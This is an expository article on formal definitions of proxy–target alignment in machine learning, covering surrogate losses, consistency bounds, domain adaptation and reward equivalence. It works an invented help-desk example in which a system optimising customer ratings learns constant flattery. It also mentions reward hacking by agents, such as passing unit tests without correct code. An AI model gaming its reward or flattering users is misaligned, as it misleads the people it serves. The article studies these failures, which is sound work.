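# Formal definitions of alignment between learning tasks, and the gap between proxies and goals

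## What is a learning task, and when does a proxy miss its target?

In machine learning, engineers write down an objective that a computer can calculate, then adjust a system until it scores well on that objective. The objective often stands in for something else. For example, a company that wants its customers' problems solved may train a support system on customer ratings, because it has thousands of ratings but no reliable record of which problems were solved. The objective that engineers use for training or evaluation is the *proxy*, and the objective they care about is the *target*. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the two.

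That verbal definition doesn't specify how to measure the gap. Statisticians, reinforcement-learning researchers and AI safety researchers have proposed quite different mathematical definitions. To see why they differ, we first need to understand the objects they compare.

### Losses, rewards and regret

A *learning task* is a set of candidate models or policies together with a way of scoring them. In supervised learning, where a system learns from examples with known answers, the score has two ingredients. One is a *loss function* $\ell(h,x)$, a number for how badly model $h$ does on example $x$. The other is a probability distribution $D$ over the examples the model may meet. The *expected loss*, also known as the risk, is the average

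$$L(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\ell(h,x)],$$

and the aim is to find a model that makes it small. Take a detector that has to decide whether a photograph contains a cow. An example is a photograph with its correct label. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is simply the error rate. Nobody can calculate it exactly, since nobody holds the whole of $D$. The engineers have a sample of photographs from $D$ and look for a model with a low average loss on those.

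Learning can go wrong because the sample is too small to represent $D$ (estimation error) or because the search stops before finding the best model (optimisation error). More data and computing help with both. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a model free of both errors can still fail at the intended job, because $\ell$ or $D$ was the wrong choice.

Reinforcement learning works with rewards in place of labelled examples. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey, describes a loop: an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, collects a reward and finds itself in a new state. The rule by which it picks is its *policy* $\pi$, and the rule may involve chance. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it collects on average,

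$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84, so the agent has a reason to hurry. (Murphy keeps the word "return" for the total of a single run and calls its average the value.)

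Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua turn a reward into a loss by changing its sign, so that they can treat both forms together. A policy still differs from a cow detector because it influences which states come up next, while the detector has no influence on which photographs people send it. Changing the policy therefore also changes the distribution of situations, and a reward that looked sensible for the old behaviour may be untested in the situations the new behaviour leads to.

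*Regret* is how far a model or policy falls short of the best available one on a given objective. For a policy, it is $\max_{\pi'}J(\pi')-J(\pi)$. For a model, it is the expected loss minus the lowest expected loss among the candidates. Since the best score is a constant, minimising regret is the same as maximising return, as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes. Regret is useful for comparisons because a return of 0.8 means little until one knows whether the best possible return was 0.81 or 5. But regret is relative to the candidates, so the best of them has zero regret even if all of them are bad.

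### A help desk with four replies

The simplest reinforcement-learning problem has no changing states, and the agent acts once and receives a reward. This is called a *bandit*, after the slot machine, and with only a few actions the whole problem can be written as a table.

Suppose a help-desk system can answer each customer with one of four kinds of reply. For a scripted reply, it pastes in the standard troubleshooting steps. For a careful reply, it first asks about the particular fault. For a thorough reply, it does the same, then waits while the customer tries the fix, which takes longer. For a flattering reply, it praises the customer, apologises profusely and promises that everything will be fine. The target is the probability that the problem gets solved, and the proxy is the customer's rating at the end of the chat, on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers in this example are invented.

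| Reply | Target: chance the problem is solved | Proxy: customer's rating | Probability under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Thorough | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Flattering | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The *reference policy* is the system's behaviour before anyone optimises the proxy. Its average target score is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.29 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.624, and its average rating is 0.587. A system that always sent the thorough reply would score 0.90 on the target, so the reference policy has a target regret of 0.276. The policy with the highest average rating always flatters. It has no regret on the proxy but a regret of 0.70 on the target, which makes it far worse than the reference policy.

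The high rating for flattery is realistic. Language models are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the language model then learns to score well on the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a score comes to reward whatever reliably won approval, including an authoritative tone and neat formatting. One result it surveys is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The company would not easily notice the problem in its logs, because only about ten in a thousand conversations under the reference policy contain the flattering reply.

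### Where the mismatch comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt to discuss such failures in everyday machine learning terms. It focuses on accidents, cases where a designer had an objective in mind, "perhaps informally specified", and the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. It sorts accidents by where things went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, so that even perfect learning from infinite data leads to harmful results. The designer may know the right objective, or have some way of consulting it, but find it impractical to consult often. Or the objective may be right, but the system fails because of poor data, a model that is too simple, or situations unlike those in training.

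For comparing a proxy with a target, it is handier to ask which part of the learning task is off: the loss or reward, the distribution of situations, or the target itself, which may not exist in written form. (An objective that is too expensive to consult usually turns into a problem with the loss or reward, since something cheaper has to fill in between consultations.)

Engineers sometimes knowingly train a model on a loss other than the one they care about. The zero-one loss is hard to minimise because a tiny adjustment to a model usually leaves its number of errors unchanged, so there is no way to tell which direction to adjust it. A popular replacement is the hinge loss. The model produces a score whose sign is its answer, and the hinge loss is zero if the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and otherwise equals the shortfall. Suppose one model gets one photograph out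 of ten wrong, with a score 20 units on the wrong side, and another gets three wrong, each by 0.1. If both models have zero hinge loss on the rest, their average hinge losses are 2.1 and 0.33, so the second model is better by hinge loss despite making more errors.

A wrong reward is more often an oversight. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so might switch off its own vision. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) mentions the number of unit tests passed as one possible reward for a coding agent. A program could pass every test and still have a bug on an input that no test covers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that this requires no deception. The agent may have exploited a weakness in the tests, or it may just have failed to generalise beyond them. Expert judgement does not reliably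 solve the problem either. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), language models that agreed more closely with expert ratings of teaching agreed no better with students' learning gains.

The distribution can be wrong even when the loss is exactly right. The usual example is a cow detector. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a model that has learned only to spot grass will make few errors on such photographs, but it will miss a cow on a beach. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports the labels a commercial image tagger gave to three photographs. The tagger labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows by the sea, its top labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

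*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment about cows and camels, and defines a separate expected loss for each environment. Suppose that 80% of cow pictures in one country have a green pasture behind the cow, and 90% in another. A rule that uses only the grass misses 20% of the cows in the first country, 10% in the second and every cow on a beach. The rule and the loss function are the same in all three places, but these are three different learning tasks, and a decent score in the two countries is weak evidence of how well the rule will do on the beach.

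Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19.06% of further pictures from those cameras and 41.04% of pictures from nine other cameras in the region, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate for the new cameras was still more than double. Cropping removes most of the scenery, so scenery is probably not the only cause of the gap.

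A cleaner test uses Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures pasted onto scenes of land or water. Only 240 of its 4,795 training pictures show a land bird on water or a water bird on land. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, found that a classifier with standard training reached 93.6% accuracy overall and 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and scene. When they left the 240 pictures out of the training set, the figures dropped to 68.4% and 33.4%. They then used a program to cut out the birds and paste them onto other backgrounds. Training on these pictures, still without the 240, raised accuracy on the worst combination to about 92%. This is good evidence that the fault lay in the distribution of training pictures, since that is what they changed. Qwen3-VL, a large general-purpose vision-language model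 from 2025, reached only 70.6% on its worst combination, even with an explicit instruction to ignore the background.

For many tasks, unlike the cow example, nobody can write down the target. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of driving "safely and comfortably". No one knows how to express that fully as a loss, so engineers might train a car to imitate human drivers. Suppose model A predicts slightly more accurately where people position themselves on a wide road, while model B copes better with rare hazards. Because wide roads are common and hazards are rare, A can easily have the lower imitation loss and still be much more dangerous. A good imitator will also copy human faults, such as rolling through stop signs. Both the loss and the distribution are wrong here, and there is no correct version of either to check them against.

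Marklund and colleagues model this situation by assuming that the designer has a true reward function over outcomes that is too complex to codify. The designer can only send a message about it, such as a data set of choices between outcomes, and the agent builds its proxy from that message. A message of $k$ bits carries at most $k$ bits of information about the true reward function, so a short message cannot fully specify complicated preferences, however the agent turns it into a reward.

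That still assumes that there is a definite target for someone to convey. Murphy quotes the "reward hypothesis", the idea that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical reward, and remarks that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Most formal work on alignment assumes a target of this kind, and the help-desk table is built on the same assumption. Its target column holds the chance that the problem gets solved, but the company presumably also cares whether the system misled a customer about the warranty, and the table has no column for that.

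### What "aligned" could mean

The help desk's ratings are plainly a bad proxy. It is harder to say which property they lack, because several candidates fit the table equally well, though some would no longer fit if a number or two changed.

A proxy might be called aligned if it has the same best solution as the target. The ratings fail this test because flattery scores highest on the proxy, while the thorough reply scores highest on the target. If the rating for flattery were 0.74 instead of 0.90, they would pass, because the thorough reply would score highest on both. But passing is reassuring only if the system can reach the best solution. If the company forbids the thorough reply because it takes too long, flattery again has the highest remaining rating, at 0.74, ahead of the careful reply at 0.70.

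That suggests requiring the two rankings to match from top to bottom. In the original table, the two columns agree on three of the six pairs of replies and disagree on the three that involve flattery. Wang and colleagues similarly define a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the order of preference under the true objective. This standard is strict and ignores the size of the differences between replies. If two replies solved 80.0% and 80.1% of problems and the ratings reversed their order, the ranking would be wrong in the same sense as it is with flattery.

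Someone who would accept that swap may prefer to require a small distance between the two sets of numbers. Wang and colleagues also define a "proxy gap", the true objective minus the proxy, which can conflict with their own criterion about order. A rating that was always one tenth of the chance of success would put every reply in the right order but have a gap at every one. The distance also depends on how the replies are weighted. The average difference between the two columns is only 0.051 under the reference policy, because flattery is so rare, but about 0.24 if all four replies are weighted equally.

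A small difference between the proxy and the true reward can also have large consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a final goal worth a large reward $M$ and an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means. After each visit to the final goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can receive $M$ again. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives $M/20$. The best policy under the proxy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, because a steady $M/20$ adds up to more than an occasional $M$.

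A practitioner might ask only whether the target improves when training raises the proxy. Starting from the reference policy, the answer depends on which reply gains probability. Moving 0.10 of the probability from the scripted reply to the thorough one raises the average rating by 0.025 and the chance of a solved problem by 0.04. Moving it to the flattering reply instead raises the rating more, by 0.04, but lowers the chance of a solved problem by 0.03. Researchers call this kind of outcome reward hacking, and how often it happens is partly an empirical question.

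Customers deal with a trained system, not a pair of objectives, so "aligned" could also mean a guarantee about that system, such as a 95% probability that training will produce one that solves at least 80% of problems. A bad proxy does not always cause harm. If the system tries replies at random from the reference policy, there is a 37% chance that a hundred attempts include no flattery, in which case it never learns that flattery is rewarded. Even with a faithful proxy, a system can score well in training but have learned to pursue something else, which is the worry behind the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Any such guarantee therefore has to specify how the system learns, from how much data, and which situations it will face afterwards. The table includes none of this.

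## When does a low loss on one task guarantee a low loss on another?

Several theorems in statistical learning theory give conditions under which a model with almost no regret on the proxy must also have small regret on the target. Most of them bound target regret by a function of proxy regret that is zero when proxy regret is zero. They differ in what may change between proxy and target, and in what one has to know before applying them.

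### A different loss on the same data

In the simplest case, the two tasks share the same data and differ only in their loss. A loss used in place of another is a *surrogate loss*; the hinge loss, for example, is a surrogate for the error rate.

*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) gives the conditions under which bringing a surrogate loss close to its minimum also brings the rate of wrong answers close to its minimum. The model $f$ gives each example $x$ a score whose sign is the answer. The correct label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so the product $m=yf(x)$ is positive when the answer is right. A surrogate loss $\phi$ is a function of $m$. Two examples are the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)$, and the exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, which is minimised by AdaBoost, a method for combining many weak classifiers.

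If 70% of photographs like a given blurred one show a cow, the error rate is 0.30 for answering "cow" and 0.70 for answering "not cow", which is 0.40 higher. Let a positive score $s$ mean "cow". The average exponential loss is $0.7e^{-s}+0.3e^{s}$, which is lowest at $s=0.42$, where it equals 0.917. Among scores of zero or below, the lowest value is 1, at $s=0$, so any such score has an exponential loss at least 0.083 above the minimum. For the hinge loss, the lowest value is 0.60 among positive scores and 1 among scores of zero or below, a difference of 0.40.

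Bartlett and colleagues call a loss *classification-calibrated* if this difference is positive for every probability other than 50%. A convex loss (one whose graph never bends downwards) is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there. If $\phi(m)$ is $e^{-2m}$ for negative $m$ and $e^{-m}$ for positive $m$, it falls steadily but fails this condition because it has a kink at zero. For a picture with a 40% chance of showing a cow, the score with the lowest average loss is then 0, which favours neither answer.

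For a calibrated loss, their theorem is

$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\;\le\; R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*,$$

where $R$ is the error rate, $R_\phi$ is the expected surrogate loss, and the stars mark the lowest values that any function could reach. The left side contains the target regret and the right side is the surrogate regret. The function $\psi$ comes from the calculation above. For the hinge loss $\psi(\theta)=|\theta|$, and for the exponential loss $\psi(\theta)=1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$. With $\theta=0.40$ these give 0.40 and 0.083, as for the blurred photograph.

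The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the surrogate. With the hinge loss, a surrogate regret of 0.02 guarantees an error rate within 2 percentage points of the best possible. With the exponential loss, solving $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}=0.02$ gives $\theta\approx0.20$, so the same regret guarantees only that the error rate is within about 20 points of the best possible. A 2-point guarantee would require an exponential regret of about 0.0002.

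Bartlett and colleagues show that the bound given by $\psi$ is the best possible without assumptions about the data, by constructing distributions that come arbitrarily close to equality. But those distributions contain many ambiguous examples. If every photograph were at least 90% certain one way or the other, their argument would show that an exponential regret of 0.02 guarantees a target regret of at most 0.04.

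The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model with a lower surrogate loss has a lower error rate. The previous section compared a model with a 10% error rate and a hinge loss of 2.1 with one that had a 30% error rate and a hinge loss of 0.33. If the labels are certain, the best possible value of both losses is zero, and the bound holds for both models because 0.10 is below 2.1 and 0.30 is below 0.33. The second model still has the lower hinge loss despite making more errors, so calibration only helps once the surrogate regret is small.

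### When the best model is out of reach

Bartlett and colleagues measure regret against the best of all (measurable) functions. Real systems search a restricted set, sometimes for reasons unrelated to computing power. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, consider classifiers that must be fair, easy to explain, or monotone (a "yes" for one person implies a "yes" for anyone who ranks higher). They show with a three-point example that a calibrated loss can select the wrong classifier under such restrictions. The following example has the same structure but uses invented numbers, and its lender is not allowed to refuse an applicant while approving someone with a lower income.

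| Income | Share of applicants | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 90% |
| Middle | 60% | 35% |
| High | 20% | 80% |

Without the rule, the lender would approve the low and high groups and refuse the middle one, and would be wrong about 27% of applicants. The rule forbids this. The best permitted policy is to approve only the high group, which has an error rate of 43%, slightly below the 45% for approving everyone. But approving everyone has the lowest exponential loss of the permitted policies (0.880, against 0.932 for approving only the high group). The exponential loss heavily penalizes refusing a group that is 90% likely to repay, and lightly penalizes approving a group that is only fairly likely to default. The first penalty outweighs the second even though the second group is three times as large.

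The hinge loss selects the right policy here, with a loss of 0.70 against 0.72 for the alternative. Kitagawa and colleagues prove that when the restriction concerns only which sets of people may get a "yes", hinge losses are the only surrogates that always lead to the best permitted classifier. Hinge losses can still fail if the form of the score is restricted as well. Suppose the lender's score must be a straight line in income level. A straight line can represent every permitted policy, but minimising the hinge loss over straight lines again approves everyone.

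*H-consistency bounds* are an attempt to state guarantees for the set of models actually in use, which researchers usually write as $\mathcal H$. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, a doctoral thesis, develops them for linear models and small neural networks, among others. A typical bound is

$$R(h)-R^*(\mathcal H)+M(\mathcal H)\;\le\;\Gamma\big(R_\phi(h)-R_\phi^*(\mathcal H)+M_\phi(\mathcal H)\big).$$

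Here $R^*(\mathcal H)$ is the lowest error rate within the set, and $\Gamma$ is a nondecreasing function. The *minimizability gap* $M$ is the loss of the best single model minus the average loss achievable by picking the best model in the set for each example separately.

For the lender, the best single policy is wrong 43% of the time, and a separate choice for each income group would be wrong 27% of the time, so $M=0.16$. The corresponding gap for the exponential loss is 0.028. Approving everyone has no surrogate regret, so the right side of the inequality is $\Gamma(0.028)$, which is 0.233 when $\Gamma$ is the inverse of $\psi$. Subtracting 0.16 gives an upper bound of about 0.07 on the target regret, and the actual regret is 0.02. So the bound holds and correctly allows for the failure, but we needed the true repayment probabilities to calculate it. Zhong acknowledges that nobody can hope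 to estimate or reduce the gap, because it is a property of the model set and the data distribution.

The thesis also contains negative results. No useful bound exists in general for some common extensions of the hinge loss to more than two classes, or for the usual convex surrogates for adversarial error, which counts a picture as wrong if any tiny change to it would fool the model. For smooth losses in ordinary classification, Zhong proves that $\Gamma$ grows like a square root near zero, which is why an exponential regret of 0.02 gave a guarantee of only 0.20. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) introduces smooth losses with a linear rate, which presumably fall outside that theorem's assumptions.

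### Comparisons between answers

The newest results concern language models trained on human comparisons. The model scores each answer and ranks a pair correctly if the preferred answer has the higher score. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that needs no separate reward model, minimises the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\beta u})$, where $u$ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's and $\beta$ is a constant. The target loss is the share of pairs ranked wrongly.

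Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that for a broad class of models no useful H-consistency bound connects the surrogate loss to the ranking error. Their main assumption is that for any distance, however small, some pair of answers has scores within that distance of each other under every model in the set. Near-synonyms are the natural example. Suppose people always prefer one of two such answers, and no model in the set can separate their scores by more than 0.01. A model that scores both answers zero has a logistic loss of 0.693 (with $\beta=1$), and no model in the set can do better than 0.688, so its surrogate regret is at most 0.005. But if the tie is broken in favor of the wrong answer, its ranking error on this pair is 1, while another model in the set would have 0. Because the distance can be arbitrarily small, any function $\Gamma$ that gives a valid bound for every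 distribution must be at least 1 everywhere. Such a bound is uninformative, since ranking error never exceeds 1.

This is an unusual worst case, because all the data sit on a pair of nearly identical answers, where a mistake probably matters least. Mohri and Zhong also prove that driving the logistic loss to zero produces a perfect ranking if there are finitely many pairs, people's preferences never contradict each other, and the model can multiply its scores by any factor. The two theorems are compatible because they concern different sets of models, and in the second set scores can grow without limit, so the two scores in a pair don't have to stay close together.

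Mohri and Zhong propose a margin as a remedy. If every model in the set separates every pair by at least $\gamma$, then the ranking regret is at most the DPO regret divided by $\beta\gamma$, apart from the minimizability gaps. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=2$, a DPO regret of 0.02 allows a ranking regret of 0.10. Ordinary neural networks can't satisfy this condition, because a continuous score that changes which of two answers it ranks higher has to pass through a tie. Mohri and Zhong therefore build the margin into the loss, which adds a term to the bound for the model's inability to reach the margin. For the near-synonyms above, that term is close to 1, so the bound still doesn't rule out the worst case. Their version of DPO, which requires a smaller margin for answers with similar meanings, won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of generated text. This moderate gain could have causes other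 than the one in the theorem.

### Different data

Now suppose that the loss stays the same and the data change, as when a cow detector trained on pastures goes to the beach. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call the training situation the source domain and the situation of interest the target domain. Each has its own distribution of examples and its own labelling rule. Their bound on the target error of a model $h$ is

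$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(D_S,D_T)+\lambda .$$

The term $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the model's error rate in the source domain, which engineers can estimate from their labelled data.

The middle term measures the differences between the two collections of examples that the models in the set can detect. Any two models disagree at some rate in the source domain and at some rate in the target domain. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs of models, is $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$. Calculating it requires no labels, because it only compares the models' outputs with each other. One can approximate such divergences by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. Estimating the term from samples adds a further allowance for sampling error, which can be large. For example, a model set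 with a VC dimension of 10 can label some set of ten points in every possible way, but no set of eleven. For such a set, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 0.20 even with 100,000 unlabelled examples from each domain.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the set can achieve. If no model has low error in both domains, low error in the source domain is no reason to expect low error in the target domain.

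Suppose the set contains only two cow detectors, one that relies on grass and one that relies on the animal's shape. They disagree on 10% of pasture photographs and 60% of beach photographs, so the middle term is 0.50. The shape detector is wrong on 5% of photographs in both places, which makes $\lambda=0.10$. The grass detector is wrong on 9% in the pasture and 59% on the beach, and its bound is $0.09+0.50+0.10=0.69$. The shape detector's bound is 0.65, although its actual error on the beach is 0.05. The bound adds the same 0.60 to each detector's pasture error, so it hardly helps in choosing between them.

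A more serious difficulty is that $\lambda$ depends on the target labels. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter trained on one group of users and then adapted to a new user. If the new user receives the same mix of email but has the opposite opinion about every message, the middle term is zero, and the filter's source error may be zero too. But a model that errs on a fraction $e$ of messages for the old users errs on $1-e$ for the new one, so $\lambda=1$. Unlabelled email cannot reveal this, because the messages are identical. More generally, when a proxy and a goal share the same inputs but differ in their labels, the mismatch between them appears only in $\lambda$.

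With 400 randomly chosen labelled examples from the target task, we can estimate a finished model's error rate on that task to within about 7 percentage points with 95% confidence. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a weighted mixture of source and target error. As the weight on the target data grows, the divergence and $\lambda$ matter less, but the model depends more on a small sample.

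### Transfer has a direction

The middle term is the same whichever domain comes first, and so is $\lambda$. Actual transfer between tasks often isn't symmetric. Hanneke and Kpotufe introduced a measure that reflects this, the *transfer exponent*, in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020). A source task has transfer exponent $\rho$ if, for every model in the set,

$$\text{target regret}\;\le\; C\cdot(\text{source regret})^{1/\rho}$$

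for some constant $C$, with both regrets measured against a model that is best for the target. In their later paper, *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), they interpret $n^{1/\rho}$ as the effective number of target examples that $n$ source examples provide. With $\rho=1$, 10,000 source examples are worth about 10,000 target examples, apart from constants. With $\rho=2$ they are worth about 100, and with $\rho=4$ about 10.

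The later paper uses models that set a single cut-off on a line to show the asymmetry. For instance, suppose two clinics diagnose a disease from a blood test, and the correct cut-off at both is 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. Patients at the first clinic are spread evenly over the scale. The second clinic sees few borderline patients, and the share of its patients between 0 and $t$ is $t^2/2$ instead of $t/2$. If a model puts the cut-off at 0.1, it misdiagnoses 5% of patients at the first clinic but only 0.5% at the second.

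Training at the second clinic is therefore poor preparation for the first, because a model can have a very low error at the second clinic even when its cut-off is noticeably out of place. The exponent is 2 in that direction and ½ in the other, so data from the first clinic are more useful for the second clinic than its own data. The two tasks have the same best model and the same correct answers, and the difference comes entirely from how the patients are distributed. A claim that two tasks are aligned is therefore incomplete unless we know which one supplies the training data.

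The exponent is infinite when a model has zero regret on the source but positive regret on the target. Like $\lambda$, it depends on both tasks, and unlabelled data is not enough to determine it.

### Looser measures of relatedness

Practitioners often use measures that are easier to calculate but less closely connected to target loss. A popular one is *gradient similarity*. The gradient of an objective is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the objective fastest. If the gradients of the proxy and target are less than 90 degrees apart, a small enough gradient step that improves the proxy also improves the target. The measure predicts the effect of the next step but not where training ends up.

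The help-desk example shows how much those can differ. Each reply has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score, as is standard. At the reference policy, the gradient of the average rating and the gradient of the average chance of a solved problem point in almost the same direction (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.994). The flattering reply is so rare that it hardly affects either gradient, yet fully optimising the ratings leads to constant flattery.

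*Learning efficiency* measures how much additional data helps a learner. *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* (Geisa, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) defines it by comparing the number of samples the learner needs to reach a given error with and without the additional data. If a help desk needs 1,000 of its own labelled conversations to reach some error rate, but only 500 after training on another company's conversations, the other company's data have doubled its efficiency. This is a better test of transfer than comparing the accuracy of two systems, since one system may simply have started with better assumptions. But it describes a particular learner and data set after the fact, and an improvement does not put an upper limit on the remaining loss. The paper also proves that a method that reliably does a little better than chance can be turned into one that is almost perfect when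 training and test data come from the same distribution, but that this no longer follows when the distributions differ. Data from another task may therefore help a little without ever being enough.

Information-theoretic distances between distributions bound the target loss if they cover both examples and labels. For a loss between 0 and 1, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two joint distributions (the average log-ratio of their probabilities) is 0.02, a standard inequality limits the difference in any model's expected loss to 0.10. But such distances are usually either huge or unknown. If every beach photograph has a small watermark and no pasture photograph does, the two distributions are as far apart as they can be, even if no available model uses the watermark. Ben-David and colleagues restricted their divergence to disagreements between available models partly because of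 this problem, and partly because the general distances can't be estimated accurately from finite samples without further assumptions.

*Aligned Multi Objective Optimization* (2025) studies problems in which several objectives don't conflict and can improve together, and gives algorithms with better guarantees than naive methods. These guarantees assume that the objectives are aligned, so they don't help determine whether a proxy is aligned with an unmeasured target. Even when a proxy and a target share a best solution, a small proxy regret can accompany a much larger target regret. Suppose the proxy loss is $w^4$ and the target loss is $|w|$, where $w$ is the model's only parameter. Both are lowest at $w=0$, but at $w=0.1$ the proxy regret is 0.0001 and the target regret is 0.1. The transfer exponent, which is 4 here, describes how the two regrets are related, which can't be determined from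 the shared solution alone.

### Training on the right loss can still backfire

All of these bounds assume a model that already has a low proxy loss. They don't measure how easily training can find such a model, and a proxy can be preferable to the target itself because it is easier to train on.

Missing pneumonia on an X-ray is much worse than a false alarm. A hospital might judge it 99 times worse and so train with a loss that weights missed cases accordingly. Calibration theory permits this approach. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (2010) extends bounds like those of Bartlett and colleagues to errors with unequal costs.

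Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared this with training the same type of model on the unweighted loss, so that it estimated the probability of each class, and applying the weights afterwards with a formula. With weights of 99 to 1, for example, an estimated 5% chance of pneumonia becomes a prediction of 84%. They evaluated both models on the weighted loss, which only one had been trained on. They did this for diagnosing chest X-rays with deep neural networks and for recognising small pictures from the CIFAR collections with vision transformers, where they emphasised the class that was hardest to recognise. The table gives the average weighted loss over five training runs, and lower is better.

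| Emphasised class | Trained on the weighted loss | Trained on the neutral loss, then adjusted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (X-ray) | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (X-ray) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (X-ray) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (X-ray) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

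Except for infiltration, the worst run with the neutral loss beat the best run with the weighted one. The effect on final decisions was smaller, because a better probability often leads to the same diagnosis. The hospital's utility score rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and didn't change for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by dividing what a model must learn into two parts, extracting information from the image and turning that information into a prediction. The weights are correct for the second part, but they push the best prediction to 99% when the chance of pneumonia is 50%, and to 99.9% when it is 90%. Telling these two patients apart then hardly lowers the loss, so the model is under little pressure to learn the difference. This explanation is plausible, though the experiments establish the gap in performance more firmly than its cause. Autor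 and colleagues also note that weighting strengthens the pressure to learn at extreme probabilities, so it could conceivably help on easy tasks. They chose the best point in each training run by its score on the test data, which inflates the results for both methods.

The adjustment works because the hospital can state its costs as numbers and the neutral model supplies the probabilities to apply them to. In that case, training on a neutral loss serves the target better than training on the target's own loss. The equivalent for a company that can't write down its target is much less clear.

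### No bound for the help desk

At the help desk, constant flattery has a proxy regret of 0 and a target regret of 0.70. A bound of the form "target regret is at most $\Gamma$(proxy regret)" would therefore need $\Gamma(0)\ge0.70$, which makes it useless because 0.70 is also the largest regret in the table. The transfer exponent from ratings to solved problems is infinite. Better training or more ratings can't change this, because constant flattery is already exactly optimal for the proxy.

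Adding a constant analogous to $\lambda$ in the domain-adaptation bound does not give a valid bound here. If we define loss as one minus the score, the thorough reply has the lowest combined loss, $0.25+0.10=0.35$. The flattering reply has a proxy loss of 0.10, so the analogous bound would limit its target loss to 0.45, but its target loss is 0.80. This doesn't contradict Ben-David and colleagues, because their proof requires both losses to be rates of disagreement with a labelling rule, and the ratings and success rates here don't have that structure.

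If the company removes the flattering reply from the system's options, target regret is never more than twice proxy regret among the other three. Lowering the rating for flattery to 0.74, as in the previous section, also gives a bound, but flattery would then have a proxy regret of 0.01 and a target regret of 0.70, so the multiplier would be 70. To be sure of a target regret below 0.05, the company would have to get within 0.0007 of the best possible average rating.

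## When do two reward functions rank behaviour the same way?

A regret bound limits how much of the target a company can lose once its proxy score is close to the best possible. Reinforcement-learning researchers have also studied whether two rewards rank policies the same way. If they do, any change of policy that raises the average proxy reward also raises the average target reward, even if training stops far from the best policy.

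### Changes that leave the ranking alone

Two reward functions can differ and still rank policies the same way. Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, which leaves the order unchanged. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step also preserves the order if the task never ends, because every policy's return rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$. But adding a constant can change the order when the policy influences how long the task lasts. An agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal does best to reach the goal quickly, but if engineers add 2 points to every step, it gains 1 point for each step it stays away.

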